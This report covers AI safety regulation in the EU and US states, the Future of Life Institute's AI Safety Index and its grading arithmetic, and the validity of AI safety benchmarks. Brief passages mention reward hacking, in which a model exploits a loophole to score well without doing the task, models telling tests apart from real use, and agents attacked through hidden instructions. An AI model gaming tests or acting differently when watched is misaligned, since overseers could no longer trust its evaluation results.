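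Developers of AI models with systemic risks must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the evaluation to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that the Act offers little beyond this phrase on what an evaluation should involve. Developers have to work out the details while researchers still dispute the methods.

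The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail missing from the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show that it complies with the Act in another way. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory decides which tiers are acceptable, so it sets its own limit.

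The Code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A signatory can skip external testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and is at least as safe, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

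The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. Article 101 of the Act caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer for failing to evaluate a model properly or to deal with the problems it finds, but not for a poor evaluation result alone.

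### American state laws, bills and promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses computation to decide who must comply. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

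California lets companies set their own thresholds but holds them to what they set. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework or fails to report a serious incident. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose model is about to cross one of its own thresholds could therefore publicly change the threshold. Journalists and customers could question the change, but the state would have no fixed score on which to base an objection.

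New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under the California law, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets a minimum score for a model.

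Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes SB 315, an Illinois law enacted in 2026 that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually, much as in California, but in Illinois an outside auditor also checks whether they have met their obligations. This kind of audit produces an opinion about the company's conduct, so a company could pass or fail regardless of how capable its model is.

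Audit requirements create demand for AI auditors before anyone has settled what makes one competent. California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to certify AI developers or models. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or performing AI audits. Connecticut is taking a smaller step with a pilot programme for IVOs. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027.

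Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of the state's auditor bills and then appointed a group of experts, whose report is due in November 2026. He asked them whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. The second question matters more for regulation by measurement. Without a definition, two registered auditors could examine the same company to very different depths and publish similar-looking opinions. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, a conflict of interest that registration alone does not remove.

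The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make an outside judgement of this kind a federal requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), an independent organisation would have to find a company's safety protocols rigorous enough in light of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk". Unless the law or a regulator defines the acceptable level, the auditor would have to decide it. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. In autumn 2026 the bill was still waiting for a committee vote.

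The White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, is less demanding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A signatory that receives a poor audit faces only the consequences that its board, its customers or the White House choose to impose.

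| Instrument | What is measured | Who measures | Is a number fixed? | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Answers free of 31 risks; refusals | Provider or hired agency; officials also test | Yes: at least 90% clean answers. For reference: at least 95% and at most 5% refusals | Regulator accepts the filing or sends the company back to adjust its model |
| EU: AI Act, Article 51 | Computation used in training | Developer | Yes: 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
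| EU: AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Dangerous capabilities and other risks | Developer, usually with external evaluators under the Code | No: signatories set their own measurable tiers | Developer must reduce unacceptable risks; Commission can fine it or ask it to withdraw the model |
| California: SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developer | Only for coverage: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer publishes a summary and must keep to its own framework |
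| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Developer | Only for coverage | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Developer's compliance | Independent auditor, every year | No | Publication of audit results |
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' fitness for the work | State agencies, under standards still to come | No | Unregistered auditors cannot work |
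| US Congress: FRONTIER Act (bill) | Adequacy of safety protocols | Independent organisation | No: "acceptable" risk | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Company and external auditor | No | No legal penalty |

### Should the law set the score?

Western lawmakers had practical reasons to leave required scores out of their rules. A benchmark written into a statute could be out of date before a court interpreted it. El Filali and Bedar find that American guidance shows the same restraint as the EU's AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not define what counts as a sufficient evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration asks companies to show that an AI model is credible for a particular use and sets no general pass mark. El Filali and Bedar attribute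 this restraint to how quickly the field changes and how closely an evaluation depends on the design of the system being tested.

A legislature would also have to know how a score relates to harm. Suppose a law barred models that score above 60% on a test of laboratory biology. That threshold would make sense only if models above it gave a would-be attacker substantially more help than models below it, and nobody has established such a threshold. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want is still "notoriously difficult", and that people disagree about which risks matter most. China's standard largely avoids the problem of relating scores to harm because the forbidden answer is itself what the state wants to prevent.

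The argument for putting a number in a rule is that a general standard is harder to enforce. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to "drive safely". A duty to evaluate by the state of the art resembles the order to drive safely, because a company can argue about its meaning for years and a small agency may not have the engineers to argue back.

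A company also can't loosen a threshold set in law when a release depends on it. Under SB 53 or the European Code, each company chooses its own threshold and could choose a lenient one. Its rivals might choose different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. With a common threshold, a cautious company would not have to worry that a competitor had gained an advantage by adopting a looser one.

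Opponents reply that companies will do only what the law demands. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, thinks companies may test for show and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. They disagree more about legal duties in general than about numbers. A company can do the minimum under a vague duty by writing a long report, much as it can meet a pass mark with a narrow fix, but an outsider would find the minimal effort harder to notice in the report.

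The better objection to a statutory score is uncertainty about harm, but its strength depends on the danger. A pass mark is easiest to defend where each bad answer does damage by itself, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager or reveals someone's medical records, and hardest where testers have to infer the risk of a rare disaster from a model's performance on exam questions. For rare disasters, a law could fix only the test protocol, as in Schuett and colleagues' sample rule, and let an agency decide how to act on the result. Officials would then have comparable figures for setting a sensible pass mark. They have had few so far, partly because each company reports its tests differently.

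### When a legal number drifts from its purpose

A number that serves a rule's purpose when lawmakers choose it can stop doing so later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose badly or because technology has changed. Such a rule may cover too much, too little or both.

One of the article's examples is a 1992 American law on home recording. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it regulated machines that copied "digital musical recordings" and required their makers to pay royalties. The definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. When portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law did not cover a device that copied music from a hard drive, and acknowledged that this ruling would leave the law with little effect.

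Companies and governments can also design around a proxy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it never counted as "in orbit". Negotiators closed the gap in 1979.

A fixed threshold for training computation can come to miss some dangerous models and burden some ordinary ones. If better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of skill every year, then after four years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 6 × 10²³, well below the European threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train past 10²⁵, including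 some whose models are no longer near the frontier.

Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold for systemic-risk models, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the Commission still has to use that power. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models in the systemic-risk class. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

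An internal Commission note from earlier that year helps to explain the delay. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as work to set aside. Raising the threshold would remove some ordinary models from the class, but it would not catch a small, efficient model with dangerous skills. Benchmarks and the other criteria are better suited to that task.

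A poorly placed threshold does less damage when it only decides whom to examine. If the European threshold wrongly includes a model, its developer can contest the presumption or pay for an evaluation. If it wrongly leaves one out, the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII, although officials first have to notice it. A pass mark for release has no second stage unless the law provides one, so a badly set mark would either let a dangerous model out or keep a useful one off the market.

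The article's main remedies are to use fewer proxies, state a rule's purpose in its text and review the rule often. California has adopted a form of regular review. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should change the definitions in SB 53, including the 10²⁶ figure. Frequent revision makes it harder for developers to plan training runs that last months, because the rules may change before a run ends. Announcing changes well in advance would help, but setting a threshold a year ahead requires forecasting what models will be able to do by then.

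## How are AI safety grades built, and have they changed the companies graded?

Few laws require AI developers to reach a particular safety score, but private groups already publish safety grades for companies and models. The graders choose which documents, test results and survey answers to count, how to score them and how to combine the scores. These choices can determine which companies or models rank higher.

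### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a letter

The best-known grades for whole companies are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition, released in July 2026, graded nine developers from the United States, China and Europe. The institute's home page still listed it as the current edition at the start of December 2026.

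The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers how a company tests its models, and the current harms domain covers benchmark results, privacy, known incidents and military use. The other domains are safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Most of the evidence is public, but the staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their financial ties to outside testers.

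The staff compile the evidence into grading sheets and send them to seven outside experts, who award the grades. The experts include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert gives the companies letter grades in the domains he or she knows best, using a described standard for each grade rather than ranking the companies against one another. The experts get no instructions on how much each indicator should count. The institute then converts the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and steps of about 0.3 for a plus or minus. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

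| Company | Overall score | Summer 2026 grade | Winter 2025 grade | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

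Each company in this table gets the highest letter grade whose value its score has fully reached. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-. The institute grades OpenAI's score inconsistently, listing it as a C in its table but calling it a C+ in its text. If the winter edition used the same rule, OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could represent a loss of only 0.02 points.

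One expert can make a difference of that size. Not every expert grades every domain. If four experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company from a C to a B, the domain score rises by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.25 ÷ 6, or about 0.04. That would have been enough to give Anthropic a B-. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, which is more than the Access to Medicine Index does, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company got a C because every expert thought it mediocre or because half thought it good and half thought it poor.

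Letter grades also don't always explain a company's rank. Alibaba Cloud received the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in the sixth, governance (D- against F), but Z.ai still finished 0.01 ahead overall. This is possible because two companies with the same letter can have quite different scores. An F, for example, covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

### Why weights matter

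Suppose two companies have scores in two domains, testing and governance. Company A scores 3.0 for testing and 1.0 for governance. Company B scores 1.8 and 2.0. With equal weights, A comes first:

A: 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.00

B: 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.90

If testing counts for 40% and governance for 60%, B comes first:

A: 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.80

B: 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.92

The order flips when the weight on testing falls below about 45%, even though neither company has changed anything. The two sets of weights reflect different opinions about how much good governance makes up for poor testing.

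The AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally, which is also a judgment. Information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four, so if an expert weights indicators equally within each domain, each framework indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information-sharing indicator. The order of the top four companies doesn't depend much on these choices, since each has a grade at least as good as the next company's in every domain. Fourth and fifth place are less secure. Meta got a D- for current harms, while Z.ai got a C-. Based on the published letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 44% of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally. A business choosing a chatbot for its customers might well give current harms that much weight, but a government worried about losing control of future systems would not.

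### Silent companies and Mistral's objection

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, partly because taking part is itself an indicator. It is one of ten in its domain, so with equal weights it can add at most about 0.07 to the overall score. That could decide the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it can't explain Anthropic's large lead over Mistral. Answers also give the experts more to credit, and companies with good practices have more reason to answer.

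Disclosure can count against a company too. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing finished after broad internal use had begun. The experts criticised this, but they could not make the same criticism of a company that had said nothing. In governance, some experts found too little evidence to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Much of the index therefore consists of outsiders' judgements about information that the companies produced themselves.

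Some indicators also reflect the institute's own politics. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute recruited public figures to sign it, Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long urged aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share the concern. A panel less worried about extinction would probably choose other indicators, though the shared concern doesn't make these experts' reading of the evidence wrong.

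Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected to the whole approach. It releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Mistral told Axios that the businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, while makers of closed models decide privately what is safe for everyone else.

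Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and received no answer to the survey, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. This explains why the experts had little evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the indicators are fair to open models. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). A company that gives away the model's parameters can hardly do that.

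That indicator can't explain Mistral's last place, though. If the experts had raised its grade for current harms from an F to a C, level with OpenAI, its overall score would have risen by at most 2.0 ÷ 6, or 0.33, to 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral also had no published safety framework, and a company can write one even if it releases its models' parameters. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Tegmark and Sabina Nong, the institute's lead researcher on the index, warned against reading the results as a contest between open and closed models. xAI, whose models are closed, scored close to DeepSeek and below Z.ai, both of which release open models.

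### Grading models against a reference

A model's grade can depend only on its behaviour, as it does in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark built by the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* divides harmful output into twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy, and uses large sets of prompts designed to draw out such answers. Software judges whether each answer breaks the rules for its category, because people could not read so many answers for every new model. The grade depends on how often the model breaks the rules compared with a reference system made from existing models.

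Comparing a model with a reference makes a small percentage easier to interpret. Few buyers know whether a 1% rate of harmful answers is good, but most can understand that it is half the usual rate. But a model's grade can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the reference system does so 2% of the time. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a 1% rate, the model goes from twice as good as the reference to equal to it. Relative grades are useful to buyers who want to know which products are better than average, but a regulator who wants to know whether 1% is acceptable still needs a fixed limit.

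The software judge makes mistakes, and these can shrink the difference between models. Imagine a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the judge reports

0.9 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89%

For a model whose true rate is 0.5%, the same judge reports about 1.45%. The first model is twice as likely to give a harmful answer, but its reported rate is only about 30% higher. False alarms cause most of this distortion, because far more answers are harmless than harmful. As models become safer, the judge has to be more accurate to tell them apart.

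Some newer instruments report each result separately instead of combining them into one grade. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that scores models on 17 benchmarks (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Another measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. A single grade for Google would depend on which model represented the company and which danger counted for more, and Gray Swan leaves both choices to the reader.

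The tracker is also relevant to Mistral's objection, since open-weight models generally proved easier to manipulate. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a business planning to run an open model on its own computers wants to know that the model behaves reasonably before anyone adds controls. Mistral's customers can add those controls, as the company says, but some won't.

### Scoring disclosure

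*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 based only on what they tell the public about their models, such as training data, computing power and use. A company that openly describes a dangerous model can therefore score higher than a secretive company with a safe one.

Its authors contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven wrote transparency reports about themselves, and the authors prepared reports on six more. Over the summer they scored all thirteen, then sent the companies their scores and considered the replies. Most later score changes came from these exchanges. Letting a company respond helps correct mistakes, but it also favours companies with staff who have time to argue.

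The thirteen companies scored an average of 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the other twelve averaged only about 36. IBM's result shows that a company can meet nearly all the indicators, so the low average can't be due simply to an impossible test.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025 to a level still above the 2023 average. These changes do not reliably show whether companies became more or less open, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and the set of companies changed between editions. Companies also began submitting reports themselves in 2024, and some used them to release information for the first time. The index therefore did increase disclosure, although the effect was small compared with the changes a safety regulator would want. Finding out whether openness fell in 2025 would require scoring the same companies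 in 2024 and 2025 on the indicators that the two editions share.

### Grading the checking itself

Two companies can get the same grade even if an auditor has spent months checking one company's claims and nobody has checked the other's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels to tell such cases apart. An assurance level rates how much access and checking an audit's conclusion is based on, regardless of whether the conclusion is favourable. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as its models, to have deep, secure and timely access to information, and to keep their conclusions up to date as risks change.

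The 3% failure rate from the first section's invented benchmark shows how much the level can matter. A simplified scale for checking that claim might have four steps.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents and the company's answers | Whether the claim is consistent with the company's other statements | The company may have made up the 3% or left out bad results |
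| The public version of the model | Whether new tests give a similar rate | The company may use a different version internally |
| Test logs, unreleased versions and interviews with staff | Whether the 3% follows from all the tests the company ran | The company may have withheld logs or changed the model later |
| Continuing access and records that the company cannot alter | Whether the claim stays true, and whether logs have gone missing | The test may not measure real danger |

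Most of the AI Safety Index belongs on the first step, while AILuminate and Gray Swan's tracker belong on the second. Higher steps cost more and expose trade secrets and security details, so a developer will resist them unless a law or an important customer requires them. They are easiest to justify for models that could do great damage. Anyone comparing audit opinions needs to know both the opinion and its step, because an excellent opinion at the first step may deserve less trust than a mediocre one at the third.

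### What has improved since the first edition

The Future of Life Institute says the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies by making their practices visible and comparable. In the first edition, published in late 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, as TIME reported. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. A year later, Anthropic again had a C+, OpenAI was back at a C after reaching a C+ in between, and Google DeepMind had risen to a C.

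Comparisons between editions are rough because a company's grade can change with new indicators, new evidence or new graders, as well as with new conduct. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one but added two, on safety incidents and military use, and one of the expert graders was new. xAI's F for current harms partly reflects reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children.

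Some specific practices changed after criticism. Kulp reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only American company in the index that did not answer the survey. By summer 2026 Meta had answered it, run more evaluations and published a more detailed safety framework. It had also risen from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell by a grade. Tegmark told Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. All five American companies had published or updated safety frameworks.

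The companies' practices improved less than these documents did. The experts found that Meta had undercut its written whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. They also reported complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Many of the frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds or did not name who could stop a release.

| What changed | Why the index might deserve credit | Other likely causes |
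|---|---|---|
| Five American companies published or updated safety frameworks | The index grades frameworks and lists what is missing | California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul |
| Google disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy | The survey asks 16 questions on the subject | SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Meta answered the survey | The institute had publicly called it the only American holdout | New leadership at Meta |
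| Meta rose from sixth to fourth | It improved on several indicators | Legal deadlines, and lower grades for xAI and Z.ai |

The legal explanation is strongest for safety frameworks. The institute itself observes that companies added detail to their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Of the nine companies graded, the five American ones had published a framework, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral had not. If low grades were enough to produce frameworks, some of those four should have written one. The pattern may have other explanations, since several American companies published their first frameworks before California passed its law.

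xAI offers a useful comparison between the two pressures. After the winter edition it published a fuller safety framework, which the law required of large developers. It also stopped answering the institute's survey, which no law required, for the first time since the first edition. A company that gets poor marks can respond by improving, but it can also decide that cooperating isn't worth the trouble.

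### The weakened promises to pause

While the companies were publishing longer frameworks, four of them weakened some of their most demanding commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised, in different terms, to pause if a model came close to a stated danger threshold. In an earlier version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what other companies did. In the version it adopted in February 2026, it commits only to consider pausing if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their promises.

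In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. But each said their support depended on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms everyone could verify. None said what would trigger such a pause or who would judge whether to lift it.

The index gave the companies little reason to keep their original promises. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, a B-, and its overall grade stayed at C+. Even if the experts had lowered its grade in that domain by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen by only about 0.17 (1.0 ÷ 6), and it would still have come first. A leading developer that paused could lose months of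 progress while its rivals continued, so a slightly lower grade is a weak deterrent.

Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race, and competition is the most obvious cause of the retreat. California's penalties for breaking a published framework, in force since January 2026, may have contributed, because a firm promise to pause carries a legal risk that a promise to "consider" pausing does not. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't show that the penalties motivated any company. If they did, the law encouraged companies to publish frameworks but also to promise less in them.

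The retreat suggests that any effect the grades had was too small to make companies keep a promise that had become burdensome. The grades may still have had some effect, because without the index, companies might have abandoned their promises sooner or explained themselves less.

### How to separate the effect of grades from other causes

The index's effect should be easiest to see in practices that it rewards and no law requires, but the companies' record on these is poor. None of the nine companies had run a trial with human users to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. Most thresholds in safety frameworks were still descriptions instead of numbers, a weakness that the experts had also found in earlier editions. Meta's decision to answer the survey is the clearest improvement that the index could plausibly have caused, because only the institute asks for those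 answers.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now take part. Five of eight companies answered for the winter 2025 edition and five of nine for summer 2026, so participation did not grow. His claim about internal discussions could well be true, but he has an interest in the index succeeding. Companies' own statements don't settle the matter either. After its winter grade, OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it invests heavily in safety research and tests its models rigorously, but it didn't name anything it would change. Dated minutes, budgets or staff targets that mentioned the index would be much better evidence, especially if they predated a company's preparations for a new law.

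The institute could also run an experiment using its 333 combinations of company and indicator (nine companies and 37 indicators). It could choose some of the weak ones at random to feature prominently in its advice to companies and leave the others in the appendix. If the featured weaknesses improved more by the next edition, the publicity would be the likely reason, because new laws and changes of leadership would affect both groups alike. The results would be noisy, since a company that tightens one practice often tightens related ones, but the institute could repeat the experiment every six months.

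Without a test of this kind, the causes of changes at the companies will become harder to separate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to let evaluators work inside the company in some form. The AI Safety Index has criticised the lack of independent review, so its next edition may well record an improvement, but that improvement would be due mostly to the government's deadline.

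## How well do AI safety benchmarks measure safety?

Some of the grades in the last section depend on benchmark results, which can mislead even if nobody has tried to influence them. A test may measure something other than safety, omit the main dangers, mark answers wrongly or contain too few questions. Developers can add to these errors by training a model to do well on the test, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

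### What a score stands for

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people say it measures. Honesty and safety, unlike length, can't be measured directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes its definition of construct validity from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people interpret its score as a measure of such a quality. AI developers often skip this validation. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly less than half came without any argument or evidence that the score reflected the property.

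The benchmark R-Judge shows what can go wrong. It tests whether a model can read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Agents are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe).

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the current version, in which 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They also calculated the score for a program that always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe.

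F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This score beats those of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, the highest of any model, but it missed enough unsafe ones that its F1 was only 0.702. A company that chose a monitor by F1 alone could end up with one that flags every record as unsafe.

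Part of this problem is easy to fix by using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. The program that always answers "unsafe" would then score 0.5, the same as random guessing. But even a model that labelled every record correctly would have shown only that it recognises danger in someone else's conduct, and it might behave quite differently when acting itself.

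Wang and colleagues' results give a reason to take that possibility seriously. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge to be safe, the lowest rate among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It also had the best safety score of the 18 on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. AgentHarm has a validity problem of its own, because its score depends on how much of the task the agent completes. An agent that attempts a fraud and fails can score as well as one that refuses. A weak model may therefore look safe, and a later version could score worse just by becoming more competent.

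R-Judge and AgentHarm can still be useful. Wang and colleagues treat validity as a property of how a score is used. With a better scoring rule, R-Judge could help a company choose a model to monitor its agents, but it is poor evidence about which model to use as an agent.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety, because a model knows more and reasons better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

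They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
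| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

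For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA and ETHICS were therefore in effect two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of AI safety benchmarks had this problem. It allows what they called "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary capability progress as safety progress. A company could train a larger model, publish its higher TruthfulQA score and claim to have made its product safer.

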